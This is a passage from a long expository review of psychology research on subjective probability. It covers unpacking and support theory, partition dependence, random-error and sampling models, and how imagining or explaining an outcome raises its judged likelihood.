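The farmer can have only one of these outcomes, but the probabilities add up to 164% (95% confidence interval: 134% to 194%). All four averages were also above the frequencies in the medical literature, so the separate questions led every group of physicians to overestimate. Most unpacking experiments have no outside figure to compare with the answers.

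Redelmeier and colleagues say unpacking has a memory effect when it reminds people of something they had overlooked, and an attention effect when it makes them give more weight to something they already had in mind. They count the farmer's prognosis as an attention effect. The four outcomes are just stretches of time, and a physician asked whether a patient will live more than ten years would already be aware that the patient might live for five.

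In 1996, Fox, Rogers and Tversky asked options traders to judge the probability that Microsoft's share price would end up within each of four ranges. A trader judging one range knows that the others exist, yet the probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

The actress's case is harder to classify. Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in the lower right abdomen, so few doctors would have needed a reminder of it, but a kidney infection is easier to overlook. The averages for the short and long lists cannot show how much of the 19-point difference came from conditions the doctors had not thought of.

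The students with the pruned car trees gave answers close to what they would have been if the missing branches did not exist. It is not clear that they forgot those branches, because they had just read instructions to think of a driver "inserting a key in the ignition", and the ignition system was one of the branches missing for the first group. Those students may have failed to connect the word with the question, or thought of ignition trouble and given it little weight because it had no line of its own.

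Forgetting seems more likely to matter when people judge events in their own lives. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* describes experiments in which people estimated how often things had happened to them. Their estimates for specific kinds of event added up to more than their estimate for the broader kind, even when the specific kinds covered only part of it. Those partial estimates should have totalled less than the estimate for the whole, so the error was larger than the gap alone suggests. A specific question may well help people recall occasions that a general question would miss. But it could also lead them to count the same occasion twice or exaggerate how often the event happened, and we cannot tell from subadditive estimates alone whether people remembered more or exaggerated.

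There is direct evidence that attention can produce the effect without any forgetting, but the evidence for reminding is less direct. The best is probably the difference between mechanics and students, since people who know more causes of a breakdown should more easily think of the ones a diagram omits. But that difference may instead arise because mechanics have firmer opinions about how often ignition systems fail.

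### The lost hunter

The experiments with cars and patients mostly compared answers from different people. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked the same people for a probability before and after they considered the ways something could happen. His participants were 32 men with search-planning experience, recruited at a search and rescue conference. They had each planned between 1 and 200 searches, with an average of 26.

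When someone goes missing in a forest, planners mark a search area on a map and divide it into segments. They assign a probability to each segment and to "the rest of the world", a residual hypothesis that covers everywhere outside the search area. According to Hill, rescues are most often late because the lost person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to extend it.

Each planner heard about a fictional 27-year-old deer hunter in Nova Scotia who had not returned to meet his partner. The map showed a search area of 29 square kilometers, mostly bounded by lakes and streams. The planners first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the area and how likely he was to be outside it. Half of them then judged the probability that he was in each of five segments inside the area, one at a time. The other half did the same for five routes by which he could have left,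 such as a trail running north across a stream. All of them then judged the two original probabilities again.

| Planners who considered | Outside, before | Outside, after | Inside, before | Inside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes out of the area | 19% | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| Segments of the area | 16% | 14% | 81% | 85% |

The change in the probability of "outside" differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.038), but the difference was small. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised the probability of the hypothesis they had just unpacked. Among the men who considered routes out of the area, the average for "inside" stayed at 78% while the total of the two averages rose from 97% to 100%, so some of the gain in "outside" may have come from making the numbers add up to 100%. Hill had no group that considered neither routes nor segments, so it is unknown how much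 the answers would have shifted if the planners had just thought about the problem for longer.

Judging the routes separately had a far larger effect. On average, the planners first gave "outside" 19%, then gave the five routes probabilities that totaled 72%. Minutes later they put the overall probability at 22%. The probabilities for the segments also totaled more than the original estimate for "inside", but the gap was smaller (107% against 82%). Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole.

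Most planners did not work out the overall probability by adding up their answers for the routes. This fits the 1997 revision of support theory. The totals varied widely from person to person, though, and with 16 men in a group, the 72% is only a rough figure.

Reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked can explain only part of these results. Before the planners made their first estimates, the interviewer told them that the hunter could have left the area, and pointed on the map to the trail leading east and to two stretches of boundary marked only with tape. The trail and both stretches appeared again among the five routes.

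More experience did not make planners less likely to raise the probability of what they had unpacked. Of the 16 more experienced planners, 8 raised it, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it doesn't necessarily mean the experienced men judged worse, because a planner who knows how people leave search areas may have had good reason to reconsider. The hunter was fictional, so no one can check whether 22% was a better answer than 19%.

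### How well the findings hold up

The studies with doctors, traders and planners each applied the idea to a new question. None was a direct replication, which repeats an earlier experiment with the same wording and usually a larger sample. The second fault-tree study, by the original team, came closest. Hill also cites 2003 work by Cahan and colleagues, in which 65% of physicians gave subadditive probabilities for the possible causes of a patient's chest pain.

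The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The effect appears in so many settings that a quirk in one question could not explain it. But this variety does little to establish how large the effect is, and some of the samples are small. The Tel Aviv averages come from about 13 physicians for each outcome, and the mechanics' figures come from groups of 13 and 16.

### From probabilities to decisions

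A different probability matters most when it changes what people do. Search planners update their figures with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each time searchers cover the area without finding the person, the probability that the person is outside it goes up:

new P(outside) = old P(outside) / (1 − d × old P(inside))

Here d is the chance that the searchers would have found the person if the person had been there. Suppose d is 50% and the planners start with 19% for "outside". After one unsuccessful search, the figure rises to 0.19 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.81), or 32%. If they start with 22%, it rises to 36%. The shift Hill measured would therefore rarely change where the planners send the search teams.

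A planner who added up the separate routes and started with 72% would send the teams outside the area at once. Hill notes that some search software corrects for probabilities that total too much, but that this correction cannot remove the unpacking effect itself, because the planners' overall judgment may already have changed while they considered the parts.

Naming more possible diagnoses can also change medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto a case about a 43-year-old woman with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had a fever and a headache. In one version, they read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other version also named inflammation of the blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. When only sinusitis was named, 20% said they would order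 a CAT scan of her head, compared with 32% for the longer list.

The longer list may have reminded students of illnesses they would otherwise have missed, or made them take familiar ones more seriously. Students may also have taken the list as a hint, since someone who mentions only sinusitis seems to imply that the case is probably simple. The telephone experiment does not rule out that explanation here, because the researchers had clearly chosen which illnesses to name.

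Van Boven and Epley found in 2003 that a list can also affect how severely people judge an act. Their participants read about an oil refinery whose pollution had increased either "all varieties of respiratory diseases" or "asthma, lung cancer, throat cancer, or all varieties of respiratory diseases". Those who read the longer description wanted a harsher punishment for the refinery, although the shorter description covered the same diseases.

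## When unpacking fails, and rival explanations

The list of lung diseases in Van Boven and Epley's study made the refinery's pollution seem worse, but other lists make an event seem less likely. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an experiment from 1999 in which students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from a natural cause. The two descriptions cover the same deaths, so support theory predicts that the list will be judged at least as likely.

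### Lists of unusual examples

Few people would name asthma or flu first if asked for a natural cause of death. To test whether the choice of examples matters, Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students in England and the United States eight questions each. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others read a version that named either tarantulas, a typical pet for a child to hate, or horses, an atypical one, as in "horses or some other types of pets". Every version added "as opposed to loving all pets", so they all described the same event.

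Two more groups answered the packed question after spending a minute memorizing a list of words that included the typical or the atypical example.

| What the students read | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Packed question | 56.2% |
| Question naming a typical example | 57.3% |
| Question naming an atypical example | 44.6% |
| Packed question, after memorizing a typical example | 55.1% |
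| Packed question, after memorizing an atypical example | 55.0% |

The averages leave out one of the eight questions, because students rated its examples the opposite way from what the researchers had expected.

Naming an atypical example lowered the probability by almost 12 percentage points. The odds fell from 1.28 to 0.81. If "loving all pets" kept the same support, the theory's formula implies that the description lost about 37% of its support. This result violates the first part of the inequality, s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2), which is in both the 1994 and 1997 versions of the theory. It doesn't show whether parts gain support when people judge them separately, because nobody in this experiment judged them separately.

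The results from the groups with the memory task make reminding a less likely explanation. Students who had just memorized "horses" presumably had horses in mind, yet they answered almost exactly like students who had not. An example apparently has to be in the question itself to change the answer. This conclusion is less secure than the 12-point drop, because the contrast was clear when the researchers compared students but not when they compared the seven questions.

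In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues also found that typical examples made no difference to the judged probability and atypical ones lowered it. Rottenstreich had written the 1997 revision of support theory with Tversky, and he and his co-authors concluded that the theory as it stood could not account for these findings.

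They proposed instead that people interpret descriptions narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of a few typical diseases, and someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly of those three. The named examples may then replace the typical ones instead of adding to them. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that atypical examples should therefore lower the judged probability if they have little support and raise it if they have a lot. Sloman and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and later studies found similar effects on people's estimates of how long a task would take and how much they would spend.

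One objection is that readers infer what the questioner means from the examples. If a question names only Warsaw, Budapest and Prague before adding "or some other European city", a reader may take it to be about Eastern Europe. A lower answer would then be reasonable, because the reader would be judging a smaller event. The researchers tried to prevent this by spelling out the alternative, as they did with "loving all pets". This makes misreading less likely, but a hurried reader might still take the examples to define the category.

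The European cities come from the study of diversity effects, where participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Some read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", while others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". The researchers had matched the examples for typicality and support, so adding up support should give about the same answer for both lists. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, the more varied examples generally led to higher judged probabilities. A varied list may bring more of the category to mind, since Helsinki might make someone think of Stockholm, while Budapest mostly makes them think of Prague, which is already on the list.

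All this makes the effect of listing alone much less dependable than the effect of judging parts separately. Even Rottenstreich and Tversky, in 1997, found that a list raised the judged probability in only two of the three problems where they had predicted it would. One was the homicide problem, and the other concerned a criminal trial, where people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" was more likely than that the trial "will not result in a guilty verdict". Many people probably forget about hung juries. Both lists also covered every possibility, so neither ended with a vague "some other".

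### Adding support or averaging it

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggested three ways to repair the theory. The first lets an example have negative support, so that naming horses counts against the idea that Sarah hates some pets. This would require further changes to the formula, since a description with support of −1 would get a probability of −50% against an alternative with support of 3. The second is that named examples replace better ones, as in the narrow interpretation. The third is that people average the support of the examples instead of adding it.

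Suppose a typical natural cause of death has a support of 6, an atypical one has 2, and the alternative has 5. Someone who reads "a natural cause" and thinks of a typical one gives it 6/(6 + 5), or 55%. If the description also names the atypical cause, adding the two supports gives 8/(8 + 5), or 62%, while averaging them gives 4/(4 + 5), or 44%. Naming a second typical cause would leave the average at 6 and the probability at 55%. Averaging can therefore account for why the probability drops when the examples are atypical and doesn't change when they are typical.

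There was already evidence that people sometimes average. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked 174 students at Ohio University to rank events from most to least likely. The events included "Syria and Israel will sign a peace treaty by the end of this year", a prediction about the ratings of *The Cosby Show*, and a statement that at least one of the two would come true. "A or B" cannot be less likely than A or than B, but more than 80% of the rankings put it below at least one of them.

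Spelling out "A or B, or both" made no difference, so the students had not simply taken "or" to rule out both events happening. They had to rank the events without ties, so a student who thought all three equally likely would have made an error two times out of three by chance, but the observed error rate was higher. In most comparisons, students ranked "A or B" between A and B more often than above or below both, as they would if they were averaging the two probabilities.

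People may average in some kinds of judgment and add in others. In a 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, people who had read about Linda thought it more likely that she was a journalist than that she was "a journalist or a realtor". They did not make this error about a randomly chosen American. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski therefore suggested that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequency. Their own earlier result fits this poorly, because naming asthma and flu lowered people's answers to a question about natural causes of death, which seems to be a question about frequency.

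### When two opposite answers total less than 100%

Superadditivity can also appear without any list. *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) reported judged probabilities for a statement and its opposite that totaled about 90%. This contradicts support theory's formula, which makes the two total 100% whatever the support values.

The discounting weight, w, shows the size of the problem. It is the share of its support that the alternative keeps. If two opposite statements have equal support, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + w), so a weight of 1 gives 50% for each. To get 45% for each, and 90% in total, w has to be about 1.22. This means the alternative gains support instead of losing it as it usually does. Brenner and Rottenstreich's version of the theory allows this because it has separate support values for focal and alternative hypotheses.

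Macchi and colleagues explained totals both above and below 100% by how much supporting evidence people gather for each statement. People can easily think of reasons to believe that a student has a particular major, but they can think of almost none to believe that gasoline has a higher freezing point than alcohol.

It is unclear how common these low totals are. Brenner and Koehler regarded them as exceptions, but *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that most studies of the question have found totals below 100%. In one, by Villejoubert and Mandel, the totals averaged 91.6%. The disagreement is easy to miss because that paper calls totals below 100% "subadditive", while support theory uses the word for totals above 100%. Differences in the task may partly explain the disagreement, since some of these studies asked people to work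 out probabilities from evidence rather than give a general opinion.

### Starting from an equal split

Adding detail to a description may change people's probability estimates by changing how many possibilities they think there are. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They argued that people lean toward an "ignorance prior", which divides the probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind. A set of possibilities that covers everything without overlap is called a partition, and *partition dependence* is the tendency for estimates to change with the partition.

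Their best-known example is about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two possibilities, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, and so a starting point of 1/7. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen suggested that people start with the equal split and then adjust too little for what they know.

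Suppose someone's knowledge about the forecast would justify a probability of 20%, but they move only three quarters of the way from their starting point to that figure. They would answer 27.5% if they started from 50%, and 18.6% if they started from 1/7, or about 14.3%.

The same process produces totals above 100%. If people judge four college majors one at a time and start each judgment from 1/2, moving three quarters of the way toward a consistent set of beliefs, the total is

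0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × (4 × 50%) = 125%

With two majors, the total is exactly 100%. This reproduces the main pattern support theory was designed to explain, without assuming that anyone forgets or neglects the unnamed majors.

Researchers can tell the theories apart by checking whether many answers are close to 1/7, which support theory gives no reason to expect. They can also ask about an event that covers most of the possibilities. If it covers five of the seven days, a question that brings all seven to mind should raise its judged probability from around 1/2 toward 5/7, whereas the same kind of question should lower the judged probability of Sunday alone.

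*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data.

| Event | Starting points the wordings suggest | Average with the two-way wording | Average with the many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|
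| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 1/2 or 1/7 | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| A sports result | 1/2 or 1/7 | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| One stock out of 30 rises the most | 1/2 or 1/30 | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| A weather event covering five of seven possibilities | 1/2 or 5/7 | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 1/2 or 1/10 | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, including the reversal for the event covering five possibilities. The difference for the stock was too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference for the sports result passed one statistical test but not another. Most of the effects were also smaller than in 2003. For the Sunday question, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an estimated gap of a little over half for the original questions combined. The original samples were small, with 94 people answering the first set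 of questions and 42 answering the question about five possibilities, so the effects were likely to shrink somewhat.

The wording also seems to only partly determine the starting point. Of the people who read the two-way wording about Sunday, 34% answered within five percentage points of 1/7, and only 19% answered that close to 1/2. With the many-way wording, 48% answered close to 1/7. Many people evidently count the days of the week with either wording.

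One study in the replication asked participants to choose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's share price rose the most that day among the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. In the 2003 study, 23% chose the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested 30. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. But the wording of the stock question had not clearly changed people's stated probabilities either, so there was little reason to expect it to change their choices.

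The replication also differed from the original by asking everyone for the probability that each event would not happen. This may have encouraged people in both groups to think in terms of two possibilities, and so weakened the effect of the wording. The pairs of answers generally totaled about 100%, except on the stock question in its many-way wording, where the averages totaled 93.5%.

Fox and Clemen connected partition dependence to the fault-tree studies. They argued that forgotten branches, unclear categories and hints from the researcher could not fully explain partition dependence. They found it with both continuous quantities and separate events, and even among leading experts in decision analysis. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, as one would expect if knowledge moves people away from the equal split.

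The doctors who judged the actress's stomach pain give mixed evidence. They put gastroenteritis at 31% when the list had three options and at 16% when it had six, very close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. But their figures for ectopic pregnancy must have been 19% and 15%, because the answers had to total 100%. If doctors had moved away from the equal split by the same fraction for every diagnosis, the longer list would have lowered both figures by the same number of points, but gastroenteritis fell by 15 points and ectopic pregnancy by 4.

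Lists of atypical examples are a clearer problem. "Horses or some other types of pets" can only suggest more ways for Sarah to hate a pet. Someone who counts horses, other pets and no pets as three possibilities would start from 2/3, and someone who ignores the example would still start from 1/2, so neither starting point explains why the answer fell.

### Random error

Martin Hilbert in 2012, and Fintan Costello and Paul Watts in 2014, argued that random errors in memory and thought could produce many apparent biases in probability judgment. In Costello and Watts's model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many fit, but misreads each case with some probability d. Of the cases that fit, the person counts a fraction 1 − d. Of those that don't, the person wrongly counts a fraction d. If P is the true proportion, the average answer is

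(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Errors raise low probabilities because more cases can be wrongly counted than missed. They lower high probabilities for the opposite reason and leave 50% unchanged. With d at 0.1, a cause of death with a true share of 20% gets an average estimate of 26%, and one with a true share of 30% gets 34%. These estimates add up to 60%, but a single question about both causes gets an average estimate of 50%.

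*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives the same equation without assuming misreading. In this model, a person imagines N cases and then moves the resulting proportion toward 1/2, because a few cases are a poor guide to a probability. For example, if two of eight imagined cases fit, the person might add one that fits and one that doesn't, and answer 3/10 instead of 2/8. With eight cases, this adjustment has the same average effect as setting d to 0.1.

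Both models predict a total of 1 + (n − 2) × d for n possibilities that cover everything. When d is 0.1, the total is 100% for two possibilities, 120% for four and 180% for ten. If the possibilities are equally supported, support theory with a constant discounting weight of 0.8 gives similar totals for two and four (100% and 118%) but only 122% for ten. An experiment that asked about many possibilities could therefore distinguish the theories, provided the weight stayed constant.

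Some evidence suggests that the excess does not depend on verbal descriptions. In an experiment in *Dissecting Bayes*, participants saw samples of 5 or 30 points and estimated the probability that a new point would land in a given region. Their estimates for two separate regions added up to more than their estimate for the two combined. A model with a constant excess fitted much better than one with no excess, and the equation for random error gives a constant excess when there are two parts. (The paper calls this result "super-additive", again reversing the usage in support theory.) Participants didn't have to remember a list of causes or unpack a phrase, so neglected possibilities seem a strained explanation here.

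Random error explains little, however, when researchers change only the wording of a question. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" have the same true proportion, so the equation gives both the same average answer. If longer descriptions also caused more errors, answers would move closer to 50%, which might explain why a list raises a low probability. But on the questions with atypical examples, the average answer fell from 56% to 45%, and an equal extra pull toward 50% on every question could not move the average from above 50% to below it.

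### Imagining a few cases

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2017), note that people often have to think of the possibilities themselves and cannot think of all of them. They propose that people sample a few, moving from one to the next, and that the wording of a question influences where they start.

Their model uses a standard computing method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the person has one possibility in mind and considers another, usually a similar one. If the new possibility is at least as probable given the evidence, the person moves to it. If it is less probable, the person moves only some of the time:

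chance of moving = probability of the new possibility / probability of the current one

If the person does not move, the current possibility counts again. The judged probability of an event is the share of steps spent on possibilities that belong to it. With enough steps, this share becomes correct wherever the person started. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that stopping early can still be rational, because thinking takes time and effort.

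In an invented example, a death has three possible causes: heart disease (60%), asthma (10%) and an accident (30%). The true probability of a natural cause is therefore 70%. Suppose that at each step the person is equally likely to consider either of the other two causes.

Someone who starts from heart disease seldom leaves it. They have a 50% chance of considering an accident and, if they do, a 50% chance of moving to it, so after one step they have a natural cause in mind 75% of the time. Someone who starts from asthma will move to whichever cause they consider next, since both others are more probable, so after one step they have a natural cause in mind only 50% of the time. After a second step, the chance is about 71% from either start. A person who bases their estimate on these two steps would, on average, give a natural cause a probability of 73% after starting from heart disease and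 60% after starting from asthma.

A list of atypical examples thus lowers the judged probability because it starts people on possibilities they quickly abandon, sometimes for possibilities outside the category. In this example, the effect has almost gone by the second step. If people judge probability this way, the wording should matter more when they have less time or are distracted. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction, and their results partly agreed with it. Neither version of support theory makes a prediction about time.

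Another finding separates the two theories more sharply. Windschitl and Chambers reported in 2004 that people judge an outcome more probable after reading a list of implausible alternatives to it. In support theory, naming more alternatives can only add to their support, so the outcome's judged probability should fall or stay the same. Splitting the probability equally among the options also predicts a fall, because there are more options. The sampling model can explain the rise, because people who start from an implausible alternative soon move to something better, often the outcome in question.

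The model can fit so many findings partly because a researcher can choose the number of steps, the starting point and which possibilities count as similar. Dasgupta and colleagues also do not insist that people follow this algorithm exactly. The model is compatible with older explanations too. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think more words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter, because words beginning with *k* come to mind more easily. *The Bayesian Sampler* points out that anything that makes cases easier to imagine should change a judgment based on imagined cases.

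### Which findings the theories explain

The theories can be compared in their simplest forms, before anyone adds assumptions to fit a particular result.

| Finding | Support theory (1997) | Equal split | Random error | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals rise as people judge more parts separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two opposite answers total less than 100% | No | No | No | No |
| Atypical examples lower the judged probability | No | No | No | Yes |
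| Answers cluster near 1/7 when the wording suggests seven options | No | Yes | No | No |
| Implausible alternatives make an outcome seem more probable | No | No | No | Yes |
| Totals rise when evidence favors every option | Only if the discount grows | No | No | No |

Every rival predicts the result in the first row, so the oldest evidence for support theory cannot settle the matter. The last row is the best evidence that judged support itself affects probability judgments. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky's participants judged the probability of each of four possible majors for a student who had taken statistics, and their answers totaled 218%. If people held consistent beliefs and merely leaned toward 1/2, whether through an equal split or random error, the average total could not exceed 200%, even if they ignored the evidence completely. The simplest sampling model can exceed 200%, but its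 predictions depend only on how probable the majors are relative to each other, so evidence that makes all four twice as strong would not change them.

More than one process may affect the same judgment. Someone could start by splitting the probability equally among the options, think of a few cases that the wording brings to mind, and make random errors in counting them. Most experiments cannot separate these processes, because they compare average answers to two wordings and each process can change an average.

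Researchers also still disagree about whether naming typical examples raises judgments. Sloman and colleagues found that it made no difference, while Dasgupta and colleagues report both raising and lowering judgments within one experimental setup by varying the examples. *The samplr package*, which provides software for sampling models, describes the effect as lower judgments for questions with unlikely examples than for questions with likely ones. That comparison cannot settle the disagreement, because the gap would appear even if likely examples had no effect and unlikely ones lowered judgments. Only a comparison with the packed question, which names no examples, can show whether likely examples raise judgments.

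## What imagining or explaining an outcome does to its probability

Most of the experiments so far changed the wording of a question or split it into several. In another line of research, the question stays the same, but people imagine that an outcome has happened, or explain why it might, before judging how likely it is. This is closer to reading a scenario, which usually follows one course of events instead of listing many ways something could happen.

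Ross, Lepper and colleagues published the first clear demonstration in 1977. Their participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained an event that might have happened later in a patient's life, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they still judged it more likely than did people who had not explained it. Psychologists call this the *explanation bias*.

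### Imagining one outcome

Explaining an event connects it to its causes, and those connections might make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, proposed that the effect doesn't require these connections. An event might seem more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine, which would make the effect an example of the availability heuristic.

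Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team were more inclined to predict an invitation to a major bowl game than students who imagined a bad one. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no clear difference in either experiment.

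According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea that imagining a thing resembles seeing it. In both cases, an expectation guides which information a person takes in. Someone who has pictured Carter's victory speech may then pay more attention to polls that favor him. However, comparing the two groups doesn't show whether imagining a Carter win raised students' estimates of his chances, imagining a Ford win lowered them, or both.

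Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners in Arizona, gave some information about cable television, and asked others to imagine enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only got the information. The subscriptions show that imagining can affect behavior, but they are weak evidence that it raises judged probability, because picturing an evening of films may just make people want cable.

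### Outcomes that are hard to imagine

If judged probability depends on how easily people can imagine an outcome, then an outcome they struggle to imagine should seem less likely after they try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 with an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, which they told students was spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and headaches. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which are harder to picture. Half of each group also imagined catching the disease and having the symptoms.

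Students who imagined having the aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about those symptoms. Imagining the inflamed liver had the opposite effect. The comparison groups read the same symptoms, so the symptoms alone cannot explain the difference. The students apparently took the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that they were unlikely to get it.

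A scenario can therefore lower the judged probability of its outcome if readers cannot picture the events. More detail may raise that probability by giving them something to picture, or lower it by adding things they can't picture. Tešić and Hahn describe it as a consistent finding that explanations increase confidence, and they list simplicity among the features that make explanations more believable, so a long, intricate story may be less believable than a simple one.

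### Treating a hypothesis as true

Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), three years before he and Tversky published support theory. He argued that the effect comes from how people approach the task. To explain why Carter won, a person has to assume for the moment that he did, and then see how well that assumption accounts for what they know. Koehler called this assumption a "conditional reference frame".

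He identified three changes that follow from it. First, people represent the problem differently, thinking about Carter winning rather than about a contest between two candidates. They also evaluate evidence differently, so a close poll in Ohio may suggest to them that Carter could win the state, although it would look equally good for Ford to someone who had assumed a Ford victory. Finally, they search for different information, perhaps going through the states Carter could win. When they drop the assumption and judge the probability, they still have the results of that one-sided thinking.

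On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. The experiment with the invented disease is a problem for that claim, because students who imagined the inflamed liver also had to assume they were ill, yet they became less confident. Koehler's account might explain this result, because people who assume a hypothesis also check how plausible it is, and some hypotheses will seem implausible. In that case, assuming the hypothesis is not enough to raise confidence, and how easily people can build a convincing picture still matters.

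The availability explanation requires only that the imagined outcome become easier to think of. Koehler's account differs mainly in its claim about the alternatives, which is that people become more confident in a hypothesis because they neglect viable alternatives while assuming it is true. An experiment that asked people for their reasons as well as their judgments gives some evidence on this.

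### Explaining a second outcome

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave students at Indiana University files on two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each file included four answers from a test of whether the man preferred risky or cautious actions. Two answers were risky and two were cautious, so the files contained no evidence that risk-taking was related to success.

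Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters (a positive relationship), why they might make worse ones (a negative relationship), or why risk-taking might not matter. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other, and a control group did math problems instead. All the students then rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. The analysis covered 307 students.

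The control group averaged 8.24. Students who explained a positive relationship averaged 10.12, and those who explained a negative one averaged 5.87. Explaining why there might be no relationship made almost no difference (8.10). All the students had the same evidence about firefighters, and those who explained a relationship had added only their own reasons, written down a few minutes earlier.

The effect disappeared when students also explained a second possibility. The results do not fit the simplest account of this, which is that students averaged the two possibilities.

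| Relationships the students explained | Rating if students had averaged the two | Actual ratings, for the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 8.0 | 8.69 and 8.93 |
| Positive and none | 9.1 | 8.38 and 8.57 |
| Negative and none | 7.0 | 8.24 and 8.46 |

All six ratings are close to the control group's 8.24, and chance could easily produce differences as large as those between them. Students who explained both a negative relationship and no relationship had written no arguments in favor of risk-taking, but they still rated the relationship as mildly positive, as the control group had. They were also as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so they had not chosen the middle of the scale out of confusion.

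The results are also evidence that the students were not only trying to please the researchers. A student who took each explanation as a hint about the right answer should have given an estimate between the two hints.

Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes people realize the outcome is less predictable than they thought, and so leads them to consider further possibilities. But the students' written reasons suggest that the second explanation only restored the range of possibilities people normally consider, which the first had narrowed. When they justified their ratings, students who had explained two relationships mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships, close to the control group's 1.55, while those who had explained only one mentioned 1.29.

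The narrowing fits Koehler's account. In the control group, 81% of students mentioned a positive relationship, 39% mentioned no relationship and 35% mentioned a negative one. Students who had first explained a positive relationship all mentioned it, but only 16% mentioned no relationship and 9% a negative one. The alternatives lost more mentions than the explained relationship gained. But students wrote their reasons after choosing a rating, so they may have picked reasons to match it.

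Earlier studies had found that explaining the opposite outcome reduces the bias. Hirt and Markman showed that explaining other alternatives also reduces it, as long as they are believable. In their third experiment, the more plausible people found the alternative, the more explaining it corrected their judgments.

Without such a correction, the effect can last. Craig Anderson found in 1983 that people who had explained a theory about social behavior remained more confident in it a week later. A vivid image at the moment of judgment cannot fully explain an effect that lasts this long. People may remember the arguments they came up with, or just the conclusion they reached.

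### Political experts and scenario exercises

The students had no reason to hold firm opinions about firefighters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried a similar exercise on people who already had opinions about the subject they were given. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political experts over about 20 years and checked them against events. He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticize their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters.

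Tetlock then tested a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wide range of futures and work out a full story of how each could come about. His experts did this for the possible breakup of Canada and for the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, they first considered the general possibility that the country would break up, then increasingly specific versions of it. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States.

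Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average, according to a discussion of the book on Econlib (2006).

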